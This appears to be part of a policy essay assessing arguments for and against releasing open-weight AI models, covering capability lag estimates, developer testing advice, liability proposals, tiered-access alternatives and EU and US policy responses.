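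It is less clear whether the gap is still narrowing. In July 2026 AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated a lag of 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025. But Epoch AI's estimate for general ability was around three months in October 2025, slightly less than the later figure. Estimates also depend on the test used. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on.

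A lag of a few months gives defenders some time to find and fix flaws with the best closed models before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. This helps only if defenders can act within months. The open models are also cheap to use when they arrive. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with the closed Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. But the simulated networks had no active defenders, and GLM-5.2 stalled partway through a 32-step attack on one of them.

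The ICML paper expects the gap between open and closed models to narrow "significantly" and lists this among the benefits of openness. Better open models do benefit honest users, but they also help attackers. The companion paper's hope that attackers will move on to closed models requires closed models to stay well ahead, which conflicts with the narrowing that the ICML paper counts as a benefit.

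It is also doubtful that today's models still belong to the mid term as Eiras et al. define it. They probably do in terms of method, because developers have mostly scaled up and extended existing techniques, and Eiras et al. expected more agentic systems at this stage. The case is harder to make for capability, because the mid term is supposed to end before abilities radically improve. There was once no evidence that models were finding new flaws, and they have now found hundreds. The ICML paper's argument for releasing models covers today's models only if they are still mid-term, and even then some of its reasons no longer apply to them.

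### How the balance can change

As an invented example, suppose a developer is considering open release for three models, each more capable than the last. Openness brings a yearly benefit, measured in arbitrary units, and adds some chance each year of a serious attack that would do 10,000 units of harm.

| Invented model | Yearly benefit of openness | Added yearly chance of attack | Expected yearly cost | Net result |
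|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.1% | 10 | +90 |
| B | 200 | 1% | 100 | +100 |
| C | 300 | 5% | 500 | −200 |

Open release looks slightly better for B than for A, so someone who followed the trend would release C as well. But the net result for C is negative, because the benefit grows steadily while the added risk grows much faster. If better defences kept the added chance for C at 2%, the expected cost would be 200 and the net result +100. The break-even point is 3%, and nobody can currently measure such a risk that precisely. A developer who released C believing the figure was 2%, and then learned that it was 5%, could not take the model back.

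## Advice to developers and lawmakers, and how it was received

Because open release is irreversible, most of the advice in the two papers is about what to do beforehand. In the ICML paper, Eiras and colleagues give developers five priorities:

1. Publish the training and evaluation data, with details such as copyright status, and keep a log of where the data came from and how it has changed since.
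2. Test new models before release, and build better public tests for safety and for particular fields of use.
3. Audit security at several levels, particularly for sensitive uses such as mental health. This includes attacking the model by hand and automatically, scanning code for flaws, and letting outside researchers test the model in a controlled environment.
4. Compare the model with its closest commercial closed rival, so that people can see what they gain and lose by choosing the open one.
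5. Study the wider effects on society, including the environmental cost and how well the data represent different groups of people.

The recommendations to developers vary a lot in how much work and money they require. Comparing an open model with a closed one mostly means running the same tests on both. A data log is manageable if the developer starts it before training, but very hard to reconstruct afterwards. Having experts attack a model is expensive, and the ICML paper recommends it only "where financially viable", so a small developer could follow the advice and still skip the tests that would reveal the most.

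The audits also leave out a test that matters especially for open models. Eiras and colleagues suggest attacking the model with hostile prompts, but they do not ask developers to test what it can do once someone has fine-tuned its safeguards away. A serious attacker would surely try to remove them this way, and Casper and colleagues consider such tests necessary for judging the real risks of open-weight models.

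In the companion paper, Eiras and colleagues list four practices for developers to consider "whenever practical, relevant, and proportional". Two of them, training transparency and safety evaluation, largely repeat the ICML paper, with added requests for training logs and copies of the model saved partway through training. The other two contain more new advice. Before building a model, developers should talk to the people it may affect, consult ethics specialists and ask whether they should build it at all. When they release it, they should document how they built and tested it, what it is for and how well it is likely to work. If people could use the model for something illegal, developers should also consider a licence that forbids certain uses.

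Early engagement is a useful addition, since abandoning a model costs much less before training than after. But neither paper specifies a test result that should stop a release. A developer could find that its model gives real help with cyberattacks, document this carefully, publish the weights anyway, and still have followed nearly all of the advice.

### What developers did without rules

Meta fell well short of the advice on data and testing when it released the weights of Llama 4 in April 2025. A later version of Liesenfeld and Dingemanse's audit, cited in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt* (Atkinson, 2025), rates Llama 4 as fully open on three of 14 criteria, partly open on four and closed on seven. According to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), Meta published no assessment of Llama 4 against its own safety framework. The framework did not commit the company to publishing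 one.

OpenAI was more careful with the open-weight model it was planning at the time. It promised to test the model against its internal rules for dangerous capabilities, and delayed the release over safety concerns. A later Transformer article by the same three authors, *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, points out that DeepSeek and Alibaba soon released open-weight models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations.

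Purely voluntary practices have a serious weakness, because people who want to misuse a model can choose the one that is easiest to misuse. One developer's careful testing does little good if a rival releases an equally capable model without testing it.

### Who should answer for misuse

In the companion paper, Eiras and colleagues advise lawmakers to regulate how people use generative AI and not to restrict the development of open models. They propose that developers not be liable when others use their models improperly or illegally, if the models "as developed do not encourage such misuse". They make an exception for developers who obtain training data or produce models that are "reasonably known or suspected to be illegal" at the time of development. They also want the four practices to remain voluntary.

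This goes well beyond the ICML paper, whose main text makes no proposal about liability. Eiras and colleagues address their recommendations there to developers, and they list liability protection among the advantages of commercial closed models. A reader could accept everything in the ICML paper and still think a careless developer should pay for the damage.

There is a good case for giving developers some protection from lawsuits over the misuse of their models. A developer cannot know what thousands of strangers will do with its model, and the threat of being sued for all of it would probably deter universities and small companies before it deterred Meta. The protection in the companion paper is very broad, though, because its main condition is that the developer did not encourage the misuse.

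The proposal would seem to protect a company that releases an image generator trained on lawful pictures and advertised only for art, even if the company did no testing and had good reason to think people would use the generator to make sexual images of their classmates. Liability for negligence usually depends on whether the harm was foreseeable and whether the company took reasonable care, but the proposal includes neither test.

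The exception for illegal data also has a gap, because it depends on what the developer knew or suspected at the time. Eiras and colleagues praise Stable Diffusion for transparency because its makers released the training data. Atkinson cites a Stanford investigation that found child abuse imagery in the data used to train image generators. A developer who had never looked for such material would stay protected, which gives developers a reason not to look. But outsiders can find it much more easily when the data is public, so the case also supports the papers' advice on transparency.

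Eiras and colleagues accept that open models may cause harm that technical measures cannot prevent or put right. They call for "comprehensive societal mechanisms" to support the people affected, but do not say what these would be or who would pay for them. If the law protects the developer and nobody can identify the person who misused the model, the victim has no one to sue.

### Whether openness should earn an exemption

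Atkinson takes nearly the opposite view. He supports open development in principle but argues that open developers should meet the same legal standards as everyone else, including on negligence. He teaches at the University of Texas at Austin and was previously an in-house lawyer at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit that develops unusually open models. His main examples are Ai2, Hugging Face and Meta.

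Much of his case concerns what developers do themselves, such as copying protected works or collecting personal data. He argues, for instance, that when Meta released a model that had memorised a copy of *Harry Potter*, it probably distributed the book with every download. Eiras and colleagues are close to his position here, since the companion paper also denies protection to developers who knowingly use illegal data. They disagree more about misuse by others and about how much benefit of the doubt open developers deserve.

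Atkinson also identifies a problem with publishing data that neither paper by Eiras et al. deals with properly. A developer asked to delete someone's personal information from a public dataset can change its own copy but not the copies that others have already downloaded. The ICML paper's first priority therefore conflicts with privacy whenever the data includes personal information, as text collected from the internet usually does.

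His argument about safety is less careful. He writes that the potential for misuse of open models "increases exponentially", but gives no measurements to support this. He also dismisses comparisons with search engines as "whataboutism", although researchers use such comparisons to estimate marginal risk. He is more convincing when he points out that generative AI is valuable because it produces useful material cheaply and in huge quantities, which is just as useful to criminals. It is hard to argue that open models will transform research and business while adding almost nothing to what a fraudster could already do.

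Atkinson would allow one narrow exemption, or "safe harbor", for scientific research. An organisation would have to meet four conditions:

- It is a nonprofit.
- Its main purpose is scientific research and not product development.
- It releases its work only for non-commercial use, under licences that require others to share what they build on the same terms.
- It gives access only to verified researchers.

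Organisations that do not qualify could ask a democratic body for an exemption, and nobody would need one for a model trained only on licensed or public-domain material. But these conditions would still exclude almost every model that people call open. Meta fails the first condition, and any organisation that lets anyone download its weights fails the last. The exemption would protect some of the research benefits described in the two papers, but it would not protect small companies that adapt free models or hospitals that run their own copies.

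Eiras and colleagues would probably reply to Atkinson with a point from their companion paper, that regulation and legal uncertainty risk "suppressing the fragile open-source AI ecosystem". Atkinson concedes that his approach could make open development "prohibitively expensive and complex", but he thinks the benefits are not well enough established to justify lighter treatment.

"Fragile" fits university groups and volunteer projects, which often release the most complete models and have the least money for lawyers, but it fits Meta, Alibaba or OpenAI poorly. The argument from fragility therefore supports protecting small or non-commercial developers much better than it supports the general shield in the companion paper. A law could protect those developers without creating a general shield.

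### Openness in proportion to safety

Özcan and two colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels object mainly to the idea that a model must be either open or closed, and less to openness itself. They propose that the degree of openness should depend on how safe the developer can show the model to be. Most models could stay fully open. If a model crossed a defined danger threshold but was valuable to science, only vetted researchers could download it, through a process like the one for accessing UK Biobank medical data. Others could use it in a sandbox, where they could experiment with the model without getting its weights. Some models might never be safe enough for any of these tiers, and they acknowledge that most of the world would then have no access to those models.

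Özcan and colleagues differ most from Eiras et al. on the burden of proof. In the companion paper, Eiras and colleagues oppose restrictions because they judge the added risk to be small. Özcan and colleagues want credible evidence of safety first. They reason that society might discover a dangerous capability only after the weights are public, and that the absence of catastrophic misuse so far does not show that open models are safe.

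That is sensible for the most capable models, but the proposal depends on thresholds that do not exist yet. Özcan and colleagues want government AI safety institutes to develop them, and note that these institutes have quite different priorities. A threshold would have to apply in China as well as in Europe and America, or people would download the model from whichever country allowed it. "Demonstrated safety" could become impossible to satisfy if regulators interpret it strictly, since no developer can prove that nobody will ever misuse its model.

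One of their examples, a comparison of Anthropic and DeepSeek, is also weaker than it looks. Anthropic flagged its model Claude Opus 4 as potentially high-risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while DeepSeek openly released a model that scored higher on general benchmarks. They present this as one company withholding a model for safety while another releases a similar one. But Anthropic develops closed models anyway, and, as they admit, general benchmarks do not measure the same thing as Anthropic's tests for dangerous capabilities. The comparison does show that the companies had no common standard to follow.

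### What governments and Meta did

The EU AI Act is closer to a tiered system than to the companion paper's proposal. As Eiras and colleagues summarised it in May 2024, the Act limits the duties of most open-source developers to transparency, such as describing the sources of their training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" have additional duties, even if they release the models openly. The companion paper calls this category "intentionally vaguely defined", although the Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations.

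In July 2025 the EU also published the final version of a voluntary code to help developers comply with the AI Act. According to Özcan and colleagues, the code emphasises safeguards before release and clear warnings to users because developers can hardly monitor an open model afterwards. The Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission can enforce them from August 2026. The Act does not ban open release, but it regulates the development of the most capable open models, a kind of regulation the companion paper opposes.

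The US has been more favourable to openness. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a government agency, advised against restricting the weights of models then available and recommended monitoring for new risks (NTIA, 2024). It called quantifying marginal risks and benefits "extremely difficult" and favoured gathering better evidence first (Nextgov, *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House*, 2024). It also left room for the government to act later if the risks grew. This position is much closer to the ICML paper than to the companion paper, which defends open release even for AGI.

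President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025. That July, his administration published an AI Action Plan that left the choice between open and closed release to developers, as Eiras et al. had wanted. The plan also called for a supportive environment for open models, partly because open American models could become global standards, an argument Meta had also made in 2024. The plan is a policy statement, not a law, and it does not create the liability shield proposed in the companion paper. By 2026 the US government was also considering ways to limit Chinese models, many of which are open-weight, so its support for openness now depended partly on who built the model.

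There is no evidence that either paper influenced any of these decisions. Competition with China and lobbying by large companies would be enough to explain much of the American policy.

Meta, which had helped to bring the authors together, has become less committed to openness. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called open-source AI "the path forward". A year later he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would need to be careful about what it chose to open-source. The ICML paper leaves developers free to do this, so the benefits described in the two papers depend on companies that may stop releasing models openly, although people can keep the ones they have already downloaded.

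### How other researchers responded

ICML selected the shorter paper for an oral presentation in 2024, which it does for a small share of the papers it accepts. The reviewers therefore probably thought the position was worth discussing, though they may not have agreed with it.

Later work has used Eiras et al.'s case for openness more than it has examined their argument about risk. Casper and colleagues, who include Elizabeth Seger, the lead author of the 2023 case for caution, cite Eiras et al. twice, first to support a sentence on the benefits of openness and then in a list of earlier work on benefits and risks. They do not discuss the four rebuttals or the liability proposal. The OECD's *AI Openness* (2025), a guide for policymakers, discusses many of the same topics without citing either paper, and relies on Kapoor and colleagues for the idea of marginal risk. Nobody seems to have published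 a direct rebuttal of Eiras et al.

The idea of marginal risk has been well received. In January 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* described a "high-level consensus" that people should judge the risks of openness this way. But the OECD guide warns that relying on marginal risk alone can create a "boiling frog" effect, because each new model looks acceptable next to the slightly less dangerous one before it. As a hypothetical example, if ten successive releases each raised the yearly chance of a serious attack by 5%, no single increase would look alarming, yet the chance would end up about 63% higher.

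This is a problem particularly for the companion paper, in which Eiras and colleagues base their policy on a "limited marginal increase in risks" without considering how such increases add up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) includes the same warning about small increases and leaves open whether some open-weight models should have to meet special requirements.
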